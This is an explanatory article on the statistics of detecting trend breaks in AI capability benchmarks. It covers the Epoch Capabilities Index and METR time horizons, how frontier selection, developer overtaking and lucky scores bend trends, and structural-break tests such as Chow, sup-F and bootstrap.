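# Detecting trend breaks in frontier AI capability measurements, with controls for developer and model family

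## What is measured and what counts as a trend break

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, currently large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. Researchers measure their abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. With enough scores over enough years, researchers can estimate how fast the models are improving and whether the pace has changed. Several organisations report that the pace increased in 2024, and some report a further increase since late 2025. Both findings are based on trend lines through a fairly small number of models, so they depend a good deal on what the vertical axis measures and what sort of bend in the line counts as a change.

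### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is poorly suited to measuring long-run trends because most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years. Models of different ability can all score 0% on a test that is too hard, or close to 100% on one that is too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

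The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give every model *m* one number for its ability, C, and every benchmark *b* one number for its difficulty, D, much as a chess site can rate both players and puzzles. Each benchmark also has a slope, α. The expected score is then

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is a logistic (S-shaped) curve, and one can loosely read the score as the chance of success on a typical task. For a given slope, the score depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal and rises towards 100% as ability increases beyond difficulty. The slope sets how steeply the score rises.

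Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying this gap by the slope gives about 0.97 for ARC-AGI and 0.37 for WeirdML, which correspond to expected scores of 72% and 59%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs roughly 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 more on WeirdML.

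A fitting procedure estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty, because if the same models do well on one and badly on another, the second must be harder. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian fit that gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a single score.

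The procedure uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so if ECI scores bend upwards over time, the bend does not come from an assumption about time inside the index. It could still come from the mix of benchmarks. Giving each model a single score is also a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fell short of them on GeoBench, which involves images. If a developer's models are especially good at the tasks the index samples heavily, they will look somewhat more capable than they are.

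The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty does not change the gaps between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original paper used a different convention, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. A growth rate in points per year therefore means nothing on its own, as Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ*, but the ratio of two growth rates is meaningful because a change of unit multiplies both by the same factor.

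The cancellation works for a change of unit or zero point, but not for a scale stretched more at the top than at the bottom. Whether a trend that looks straight on the ECI is really straight therefore depends on the logistic curve being about the right shape.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses human working time as its yardstick. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, from one-second choices to software projects of up to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. Then they ran each model on each task about eight times and fitted, for each model,

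$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β is the curve's steepness for that model. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the model runs.

Horizons have grown too much to plot usefully on a linear axis. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes, a factor of about 3,300. On a linear axis, every model before the last few would lie flat along the bottom, and steady exponential growth would look like a sudden take-off. A logarithmic axis shows equal multiples as equal distances, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals traces a straight line.

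With logarithms to base 2, the slope of that line is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is one year divided by the slope. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. This is about 1.8 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of 3.4 a year. If the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the slope has doubled.

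The slope is also less sensitive to the choice of tasks than any single model's horizon is. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for models, and a task set that happens to contain many that are easy for models will raise every model's horizon. On the logarithmic chart, this shifts the whole line up but leaves its slope much the same, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than the individual horizons.

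When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a linear trend in the ECI should be roughly linear in the time horizon on a log scale.

### Level jumps and slope changes

Analysts usually draw these trends through the frontier series, which consists of the scores of models that scored higher than every earlier model. If four models released in order score 100, 104, 102 and 109, the frontier series is 100, 104, 109.

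A trend break is a lasting change in the path of such a series, and it can take two forms. In a level jump the series rises once and then goes on growing at its old rate. In a slope change the rate of growth itself is different afterwards. Both fit into one equation:

$$y(t) = a + bt + J\,[t \ge T] + c\,(t-T)\,[t \ge T]$$

T is the break date, when the fitted trend is allowed to change. The square brackets equal 1 from T onwards and 0 before it. J is the size of the jump in level, b is the old slope, and c is the change in slope. The slope ratio is the new slope divided by the old one, (b + c)/b. It is 1 after a pure level jump of any size and 2 if the growth rate has doubled. For time horizons, it equals the old doubling time divided by the new one.

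The two forms are hard to tell apart soon after the break. Suppose a hypothetical series has been growing by 10 points a year and stands at 100 on the break date. It could jump by 5 points and keep growing by 10 a year, or it could start growing by 20 a year without a jump.

| Months after the break | Old trend continued | Level jump of 5 points | Slope doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 102.5 | 107.5 | 105 |
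| 6 | 105 | 110 | 110 |
| 9 | 107.5 | 112.5 | 115 |
| 12 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| 24 | 120 | 125 | 140 |

The two paths coincide at six months, and from the third month to the ninth they stay within 2.5 points of each other. A frontier series might gain two or three models in that time. If each score is uncertain by a couple of points, no statistical method can reliably tell the paths apart from so few models. By the end of the second year the gap is 15 points, which is large enough to see without a statistical test.

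An analyst who allows the trend line's slope to change but not its level will mistake a jump for a change in slope, which is worse than being uncertain. For example, the best-fitting straight line through the first year of the level-jump column, starting from 100 on the break date, rises by 16.7 points a year. That is a slope ratio of 1.67, even though the series' growth rate never changed. With a second year of quarterly scores, the same fit gives a ratio of about 1.35. The false acceleration fades slowly as data accumulate, and it is largest soon after the break, when people most want an answer.

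A real series may contain both forms. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the description that predicted best on three of four measures had both a one-off jump and a steeper trend for reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Which form appears can also depend on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, with no change of pace otherwise, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule that reading out.

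### The two claims and what depends on them

One claim is that frontier progress sped up across the industry in 2024, with a slope ratio just under 2. Ho and colleagues date the break to April. The other claim is that Anthropic's progress sped up again from about October 2025. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their estimate that the new rate is about 1.9 times the old one. They measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks and is not comparable with public ECI scores.

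The difference between a jump and a slope change matters to forecasters because they usually extend the latest slope. In the invented example, the two cases agree at six months but are 15 points apart at two years. At 5 points per doubling, that gap is three doublings, or a factor of eight in time horizon. Ho and colleagues extended their long-run frontier trend by three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30. A forum post on more recent data, *METR Time Horizons*, projects a time horizon of about six months by early 2028 if the current pace holds through 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks what follows if the speed-up at Anthropic is self-reinforcing, and her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A level jump supports none of these extrapolations, because it only brings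 the forecast forward once, by a fixed amount of time.

The slope also matters for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, which contains a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration". The acceleration test requires that Anthropic observe or expect double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, and that automated research, as opposed to more staff or computing power, plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

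A footnote defines doubling as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81, not by 18, which is a slope ratio of 2 on a logarithmic scale. Taken literally, this definition could also be met for one year by a one-time jump in level. A series that normally gains 10 points a year would gain 20 in the year of a 10-point jump, then return to gaining 10. The policy partly guards against this with a further criterion, which is whether continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

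Whether progress has doubled depends as much on the baseline as on the new rate. Anthropic compares current progress both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. An analyst who misjudges the 2024 break will therefore set the wrong threshold for the later one. For example, if growth rose from 10 points a year to 15 in 2024, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research, then a doubling now means 30 points a year rather than 20.

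Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had determined that the threshold was met, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's reviewers had thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed it (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

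## How restricting the data to frontier models can bend a trend

The frontier series is a running maximum, the highest score reached so far, so an analyst who fits a trend to it uses the scores twice, first to choose the models and then to fit the line. Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome. It biases the line because the chosen models mostly lie above the trend for all models, whereas models chosen by release date would still scatter evenly around it. How far the frontier models lie above that trend depends on how many models were released, who made them and how precisely the benchmarks measured them. If any of these changes over time, the slope of the frontier can change even if no developer is improving faster.

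### More releases raise the maximum

Suppose that the models released in one quarter scatter around their average in a bell curve. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a formula for the expected best of *n* such models, in standard deviations above the average:

$$m(n) = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of x. The integral runs over every score x the best model might have. It weights each score by the density of a single model at x and by the chance that the other n − 1 models all score lower. The n in front is there because any of the n models could be the best.

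According to a University of Washington table, the best of 5 draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. If the standard deviation is 3 points, these averages are 3.5 and 5.6 points. Going from 5 releases a quarter to 20 therefore raises the frontier by about 2 points, even though the average model is no better.

A one-time increase in releases causes a jump in the frontier's level, while a steady increase adds a little to its slope. The addition is small because each doubling adds slightly less than the one before. With a 3-point spread, going from 5 to 10 releases adds 1.1 points and going from 10 to 20 adds 1.0. If releases doubled every year, the frontier would gain about one extra point a year.

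This is small next to the speed-up that Epoch AI reports for April 2024, from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. For release counts alone to account for the extra 7 points, developers would have to go from 5 releases a quarter to more than two thousand within a year. Fewer releases would be needed if scores were more spread out. The 24 models that Epoch AI lists for the second quarter of 2026 have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, which would double the effect of any given increase in releases. Even then, releases would have to reach about 60 a quarter after one year and thousands after two.

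The number of models near the frontier has grown much faster than the number of releases. Epoch AI's table has 17 models for the second quarter of 2023, so the total has grown by less than half in three years. But only one of those 17 was a contender, meaning that it came within 10 points of the best score at the time of its release, compared with 13 of the 24 in 2026. Most of the 2023 models were small open ones that had no chance of setting a record. If the 13 recent contenders were independent draws with a spread of 4 points, the increase from one contender to 13 would have added about 7 points to the frontier, out of a total rise of 36. The true figure is probably lower, because many contenders are closely related. For instance, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day and presumably share most of their strengths.

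### What happens when records carry over

The quarterly calculation ignores the models of earlier quarters, which also compete for the maximum. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, study this case with a simple model, in which the n-th score is

$$X_n = Y_n + cn$$

Suppose the n-th model scores Y + cn, where Y is random scatter with the same distribution every time and c is the improvement from one release to the next. Without improvement, the n-th model is as likely as any earlier one to be the best so far, so its chance of setting a record is 1/n, and a hundred releases would produce only about five records. With steady improvement, the chance settles at a constant above zero. The review *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) credits the proof of this to Ballerini and Resnick, who assumed only that the scatter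 has a finite average.

For one kind of scatter, the slightly lopsided Gumbel distribution, Franke and colleagues give the chance exactly:

$$p_n = \frac{1-e^{-c}}{1-e^{-nc}}$$

In this case the running maximum is, on average, −ln(p_n) above the average new model, in units of the Gumbel distribution's scale, where p_n is the chance that the nth model sets a record. Once p_n settles, this gap is constant, so selection shifts the frontier's level but leaves it with the same slope as the underlying trend.

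Suppose developers release 20 models a year, the average score grows by 8 points a year, and scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. About 16% of releases set a record, and the frontier is 4.3 points above the average model. If releases quadruple but growth stays the same, only about 4% of releases set a record and the gap grows to 7.4 points. If growth doubles but the number of releases stays the same, 29% of releases set a record and the gap shrinks to 2.9 points. A real speed-up therefore looks slightly weaker at the frontier, at least at first, because the gap created by selecting record-setting models shrinks by 1.4 points as growth accelerates.

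The formula also shows a problem at the start of a record. With only one model there is nothing to select from, and in this example the gap takes most of a year to open. Until then the frontier rises faster than the trend, which can make a real speed-up soon afterwards hard to see. If the record instead starts with an exceptional model, the frontier stays flat at first, which makes later growth look steep. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later.

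### The highest of several straight lines bends upwards

Developers also improve at different speeds. In a hypothetical example, developer A's best models follow the straight line 120 + 8t and developer B's follow 110 + 15t, with t in years.

| Years | Developer A | Developer B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 110 | 120 |
| 1 | 128 | 125 | 128 |
| 1.43 | 131.4 | 131.4 | 131.4 |
| 2 | 136 | 140 | 140 |
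| 3 | 144 | 155 | 155 |

B starts 10 points behind and gains 7 points a year on A, so it catches up after 10/7 = 1.43 years. From then on the frontier consists of B's models, and the frontier's slope rises from 8 to 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.9, which is about as large as either of the reported speed-ups. A statistical test with enough data would correctly detect this change in slope, even though neither developer sped up.

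When developers improve at constant rates, every change of leader makes the frontier steeper, because a line can only overtake another if it is steeper. Mathematically, the maximum of straight lines is convex. If A and B release models equally often, a line through all their models instead averages their trends and rises by 11.5 points a year throughout.

Totals bend much as maxima do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from company revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of the total. Todd does not know whether Anthropic can keep its pace once it has the larger share or will slow to OpenAI's. The same doubt applies to B. Its steep slope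 may partly come from catching up, and if so, projecting the frontier forward at 15 points a year would be a mistake. Todd thinks catching up may also be a factor for Claude Mythos, since Anthropic had been behind on the ECI before it.

The frontier can also hide a real speed-up while the developer responsible is behind. Suppose A again follows 120 + 8t, while B starts at 105 and also gains 8 points a year. After one year, B doubles its pace to 16 points a year. It is then 15 points behind and gains 8 points a year on A, so it needs almost two more years to take the lead. The frontier stays straight until B overtakes A. An analyst who looks for a cause around the break date will therefore be looking nearly two years too late.

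Demographers have a similar series in record life expectancy, the highest national figure in each year. Oeppen and Vaupel found that for women it rose in a straight line from 1840 to 2000. Vallin and Meslé (2009), in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, added more data, extended the series back to 1750, and concluded that the line consists of several segments with different slopes. Medford (2017), in *Best-practice life expectancy*, examined the years from 1900 and found that the rise in life expectancy at birth slowed around 1955 for women and 1950 for men. If each country had improved at a steady rate, one overtaking another could only have steepened the line, so overtaking can't explain the slowdown. Unless the data are wrong, some of the leading countries must have slowed down, which Medford attributes to diminishing gains from reducing childhood infections. He also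 found that the rise in life expectancy at age 65 accelerated. Overtaking could in principle have produced that, so this break alone is weaker evidence of a change within any country.

### Lucky measurements

Both mechanisms would operate even if every score were exact. Real scores contain measurement error, and a model is more likely to set a record when the error raises its score, an effect often called the winner's curse. If five equally able models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will be 2.3 points too high on average. The error then stays in the running maximum, because the next model has to beat the inflated score to count.

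Several recent ECI scores are close enough for this to matter. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out between April and July 2026, and Epoch AI scores all four between 161.0 and 162.5, with 90% intervals about 6 points wide. Only GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 count as frontier models. If the four were equally able and their errors were independent and of that size, the highest score would be nearly 2 points too high on average. But independent errors would usually spread four scores over more than 3 points, and these lie within 1.5. Much of the error is therefore probably common to all four, such as error in estimating how hard the most difficult benchmarks are. Common error moves all four scores together, so it does not contribute to the winner's curse.

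If the size of the errors, the number of close rivals and the rate of improvement all stay the same, luck raises the frontier by a constant amount and leaves its slope unchanged, as in the model with steady improvement. The slope changes when the errors grow or shrink over time, and on the ECI they have done both. The 90% interval is 9.3 points wide for GPT-4 from March 2023, 3.2 points for o3 from April 2025 and 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 from June 2026.

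As a rough calculation, suppose that true progress is a steady 10 points a year and that each of the three dates has five equally able models, with independent errors of the stated size. The top score would be 3.3 points too high in 2023, 1.1 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026. The measured frontier would then rise by about 9 points a year until April 2025 and about 11 points a year afterward, a slope ratio of 1.2 even though true progress did not speed up. The actual distortion should be smaller, because the errors are partly shared and GPT-4 had no close rivals in early 2023.

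GPT-4's score may still be partly luck. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version at 121.9, more than 4 points below the March version. The later version may really have been worse, but the two intervals overlap, so part of the gap may be measurement error. If the March score is too high, the frontier starts too high, growth before 2024 looks too slow, and the 2024 speed-up looks larger than it was.

### Other ways to choose the data

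An analyst can avoid some of these distortions by selecting models differently. The table shows the effect of each distortion under each selection rule. A "stable mix" means that the shares of each developer and model size stay about the same.

| Rule | More releases | A faster developer takes the lead | Lucky scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier series | Raise the line | Bends the line | Raise the line |
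| Average of all models | No effect if the mix is stable | No effect if the mix is stable | Cancel out |
| Fixed list of named releases | No effect if the mix is stable | No effect if the mix is stable | Cancel out |
| Frontier with daily interpolation | Raise the line but do not add weight | Bends the line | Raise the line |
| High quantile | No effect if the mix is stable | Bends the line | Matter less |
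| Model of the release process | Corrected if the model is right | Corrected if each developer has its own trend | Corrected if the size of the errors is known |

Using all models removes the selection on scores, but the trend then depends on which models people choose to test. The models in Epoch AI's table average 97 points for the second quarter of 2023 and 151 for the same quarter of 2026. That is a rise of 18 points a year, while the frontier rose by 12 a year. The average rose faster mainly because many of the early models are small open ones. The mix can also change in a single day, as on 18 September 2024, when the table gains six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. They score between 87 and 119, when the frontier was near 137.

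A fixed list of models leaves out the weakest ones. Epoch AI checks its frontier results against a list of the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The analyst has to settle the rule for inclusion before looking at the scores, or the list reintroduces selection on the outcome. A list of three companies also misses any newcomer that takes the lead. In addition, companies choose version numbers partly for marketing. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 in the eight months to July 2026, and if the other companies did not speed up their numbering to match, OpenAI would have more weight in the later part of the trend line.

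Daily interpolation keeps the frontier models but connects their scores with straight lines, giving every day a value. This corrects the uneven weighting of an ordinary fit through the record-setting models, in which a month with three records counts three times as much as a month with one. It also avoids the lag that arises when an analyst carries the best score forward until the next record. If progress is a steady 10 points a year, that lag averages 2.5 points when records are six months apart and 0.8 when they are two months apart, so a faster release schedule alone raises the carried-forward scores by 1.7 points. Epoch AI interpolates to avoid this. But interpolation cannot remove the advantage of picking the best of 20 models over the best of 5. It also produces hundreds of daily values from a handful of releases, and an analyst who treats these as independent observations will get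 far too narrow an error range.

Quantile regression follows the upper part of the distribution without following the single best model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used it on thousands of mostly open models to estimate the score that a given amount of training computation can achieve. They fitted the 98th percentile by minimising

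$$\rho_\tau(r) = \max\big(\tau r,\ (\tau-1)r\big)$$

where r is a model's score minus the fitted line and τ is 0.98. A model above the line costs 49 times as much as one equally far below it, so the line settles where about 2% of models lie above it. Zhang and colleagues rejected the maximum because its expected value rises with the number of models, so it would mix real improvement with how many models developers happened to train and how many weak ones they discarded.

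An analyst can also use a quantile line to test for change, by fitting it to one period and finding what share of later models lie above it. If the share is well over 2%, the boundary has moved. Zhang and colleagues found that the share stayed within 2 percentage points of its target on four of six benchmarks, but later models exceeded the line too often on a set of hard mathematics problems. *A Cohort Comparison of Lifespan After Age 100 in Denmark and Sweden* similarly uses high quantiles for human lifespans, because it is difficult to draw conclusions from maxima.

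Estimating a high percentile takes a lot of data. With 24 releases in a quarter, 2% is half a model, so the 98th percentile is almost the same as the maximum. The 90th percentile would leave two or three models above the line, which is more stable but no longer describes the frontier. If many small models were released, they would also pull any percentile down.

The most complete remedy is to model how the records arise. *Modelling the age distribution of longevity leaders* does this for the oldest living person. Births occur at random at a rate that grows over time, each person's lifespan comes from a distribution that can depend on their birth date, and these two processes determine the record holder's age. An equivalent model for AI would combine a changing release rate with a score distribution that shifts upwards, and could estimate how much each contributes to a bend in the frontier.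 Medford has an easier task, because the number of countries hardly changes from year to year. He fits a distribution for maxima and lets its centre rise steadily.

The weak point for AI is the assumption that releases are random. Companies choose when to publish a model, may hold one back until it can beat a rival's, and do not publish every model they train. A model of the release process would also have to describe these decisions, and a few dozen frontier releases provide little data for estimating them.

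### When the frontier is the right measure

For some purposes only the best model matters. A government that wants to know when any AI system could carry out a serious cyberattack needs the maximum, as does a forecaster predicting when a model will first complete a month-long project. For them, the effect of more releases is real. If 20 teams try instead of 5, the best model is likely to be better, and people can use it. When B overtakes A, the best available model does begin to improve by 15 points a year.

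Even then, lucky measurements remain a source of error. Analysts can reduce it by choosing the record holders on one half of the benchmarks and taking their scores from the other half, so that luck in the first half does not inflate those scores. This makes each score less precise. Medford used a simpler correction for a related problem. For the few years in which the highest life expectancy belonged to an Eastern European country whose figures were probably too high, he used the second-highest instead.

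A steeper frontier is much weaker evidence about causes. The claim that AI has begun to speed up AI research, for example, is about the pace of work inside a company. In the example of A and B, the frontier's growth rate nearly doubles while the pace inside both companies stays the same.

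## How the choice of break date affects the evidence

Analysts often choose the break date after looking at the chart, which makes the usual test for a change in trend give far too many false positives. Choosing the date beforehand solves that problem, but if only a few models come after it, one unusually strong model can still determine most of the new slope.

### Fitting a trend that bends

The simplest trend that can change speed consists of two straight lines that meet at the break date T:

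$$y(t) = a + bt + c\,(t-T)\,[t \ge T]$$

This is the earlier trend-break equation without its jump term, so the slope is b before T and b + c afterwards. For a given T, this joined line has only one more number to estimate than a single straight line. With the jump term, the two lines don't have to meet, so fitting the equation amounts to fitting one straight line to the models before T and another to the models after it.

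A joined line can make a jump in level look like an acceleration. Fitting separate lines before and after the break avoids this, but the new slope is then estimated only from models released after the break, and there may be very few of those.

A wrong break date can also hide part of a real change. Suppose a measure grows by 10 points a year for two years and then by 20 points a year for two more, so the true ratio of the new slope to the old is 2. If an analyst fits separate lines with the break date one year too late, the first line includes a year of fast growth, which raises the old slope to 12.6 and lowers the ratio to 1.6. If the date is one year too early, the second line includes a year of slow growth, which lowers the new slope to 17.4 and the ratio to 1.7. Both fits also show a false jump of 4.4 points at the break date, upwards when the date is too late and downwards when it is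 too early.

### Testing a date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a known break date in 1960. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Fit one straight line to all n scores. Square each score's distance from the line and add up the squares. The total is SSE, the sum of squared errors.
2. Fit separate lines before and after T, and add up the squared distances in the same way to get SSE(T). This total can't be larger than SSE, because two lines can always reproduce one.
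3. Compare the improvement with the scatter that remains:

$$F(T) = \frac{\big(SSE - SSE(T)\big)/k}{SSE(T)/(n-m)}$$

Here k is the number of parameters that may change at T, and m is the number of parameters in the two-line fit. For separate straight lines, k is 2 (level and slope) and m is 4. For the joined line, k is 1 and m is 3. If the trend has not changed, F is usually around 1.

Suppose a record has 20 models, with an SSE of 90 for one line and 60 for two. Two lines reduce the SSE by 30, or 15 per extra parameter. The remaining scatter is 60/16 = 3.75 per degree of freedom, so F is 15/3.75 = 4.0. With 20 models and no break, F exceeds 3.63 only 5% of the time, so by the usual standard this is evidence of a break.

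The 5% figure holds if the errors are independent, equally large on average and roughly bell-shaped. It also requires that the analyst chose T without looking at the scores.

### Why a searched date needs a stricter test

Testing more break dates raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tried ten dates, and the tests were independent with a 5% false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

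Tests of different break dates on the same series are not independent. Shifting the break date past one model moves only that model to the other side of the break, so neighbouring dates give similar values of F. Testing ten neighbouring dates therefore carries less risk of a false positive than running ten independent tests, and a correction that assumes independence would be too strict.

The sup-F test accounts for this overlap. The analyst computes F for every permitted break date and keeps the largest value ("sup" is short for supremum, here the maximum). The analyst then compares that value with a threshold taken from the distribution of the maximum in series with no break. Analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of the observations as break dates, because a line fitted to very few points is unreliable.

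Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives thresholds from 100,000 simulations. They apply to F multiplied by k, the number of parameters that may change. These are the values at the 5% level:

| Dates the analyst searches | One parameter | Two parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 20% of the series | 6.40 | 9.13 |
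| Middle 50% | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| Middle 70% (15% trimming) | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

With two parameters and 15% trimming, the threshold is 11.72, about twice the value for a fixed date. In a long series without a break, the test statistic at a single fixed date would exceed 11.72 only about 0.3% of the time. Searching the middle 70% of the series therefore carries about the same risk of a false positive as running 18 independent tests.

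In the example with 20 models, F is 4.0, so F times k is 8.0. This would count as evidence of a break if the date was fixed beforehand. If 4.0 was the largest F from a search over dates, 8.0 falls well short of the threshold of 11.72. A reader who sees only the chart and the F value can't tell which threshold applies.

An analyst with a rough idea of the break date can commit to a narrower search. Searching only the middle fifth of the series lowers the threshold to 9.13, provided the analyst did not use the scores to choose that range.

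Trimming makes recent changes hard to test. With 20 models, the 15% rule requires at least three models on each side of the break. If releases had been evenly spaced from March 2023 to April 2026, the last permitted break date would have been in late October 2025. An analyst using this rule in spring 2026 could barely have tested for a speed-up in late 2025.

### Trends, small samples and related errors

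Andrews's thresholds apply to long series whose explanatory variables behave the same way throughout. In a capability trend the explanatory variable is time, which always increases, so the thresholds in the table are only a rough guide. The joined line also requires its two segments to meet, and Casini and Perron (2018) explain in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that the right threshold then depends on this restriction. Analysts have to simulate that threshold because no general table can supply it.

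A bootstrap estimates the p-value by creating many artificial series without a break. The analyst keeps the real release dates, generates scores from a straight line plus random errors, and runs the same search on each artificial series. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one. Because the dates and the search are the same, the p-value allows for the trend, the uneven gaps between releases and the trimming. In the version Hansen recommends, each random error is typically as large as the real residual (the score's distance from the fitted line) at that date, and the analyst repeats the procedure at least 1,000 times.

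The correction can be large. Hansen tested a seven-parameter model of US economic output on about 200 quarters of data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, slightly above Andrews's 1% threshold, with a p-value of 0.008. The bootstrap raised the p-value to 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant. The standard thresholds are less reliable for shorter series, and a frontier series with 20 or 30 models is much shorter than Hansen's.

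*Testing Parameter Stability*, which proposes another bootstrap, reports that Andrews's thresholds also perform poorly when the size of the errors varies. ECI scores have this problem because their uncertainty ranges have both narrowed and widened since 2023.

Errors can also be correlated over time. Models in the same family share data, methods and sometimes a base model, so if one scores above the trend, the next probably will too. A run of high scores can then look like a trend break. For estimating a simple average, n observations carry about as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones if the correlation between neighbours is ρ and decays geometrically with distance. With ρ = 0.5, 20 models provide about as much information as 7 independent ones.

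Analysts can adjust the test for correlated errors by using a larger estimate of the uncertainty. Casini and Perron warn that strong correlation can still distort the false-alarm rate, and that the adjustment can make real breaks harder to detect. This is partly because a real bend in the trend makes the residuals from a single straight line correlated, so the adjustment treats part of the break as noise. Hansen's bootstrap does not solve the problem, because it assumes uncorrelated errors. An analyst could generate artificial errors with the right correlation, but would have to estimate that correlation from the same few models.

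### When a date only seems known in advance

Economists argued about these problems in the late 1980s and early 1990s, in a dispute over whether economies return to a stable growth path after a shock. In one view, output fluctuates around a trend line and eventually comes back to it. In the other, each period starts from wherever the last one ended:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + e_t$$

Here μ is the average growth per period and e is a random shock. Economists say such a series has a unit root, which means that a shock shifts it permanently. AI progress might behave this way if a laboratory discovers a better training method and uses it in every later model.

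Nelson and Plosser tested 14 US economic series in 1982 and could not reject a unit root in 13 of them, according to *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends* (Stock, 1994). *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that the standard tests can fail to reject a unit root when a series really fluctuates around a trend with a single break. When Perron allowed for a drop in level at the crash of 1929, he rejected the unit root for 11 of the 14 series. He also rejected it for postwar US output after allowing for a change in slope at the oil shock of 1973. In his account, only these two shocks had lasting effects on the economy.

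Perron's conclusion depended on treating the two events as exogenous, meaning that they came from outside the process that normally generates the data. Zivot and Andrews rejected that assumption in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock* (1990; journal version 1992). They let the data determine the break date and used thresholds that accounted for the search. The evidence against a unit root weakened for many of Perron's series but strengthened for several others, including industrial production and real and nominal output. Estimating the break date therefore does not automatically overturn a finding.

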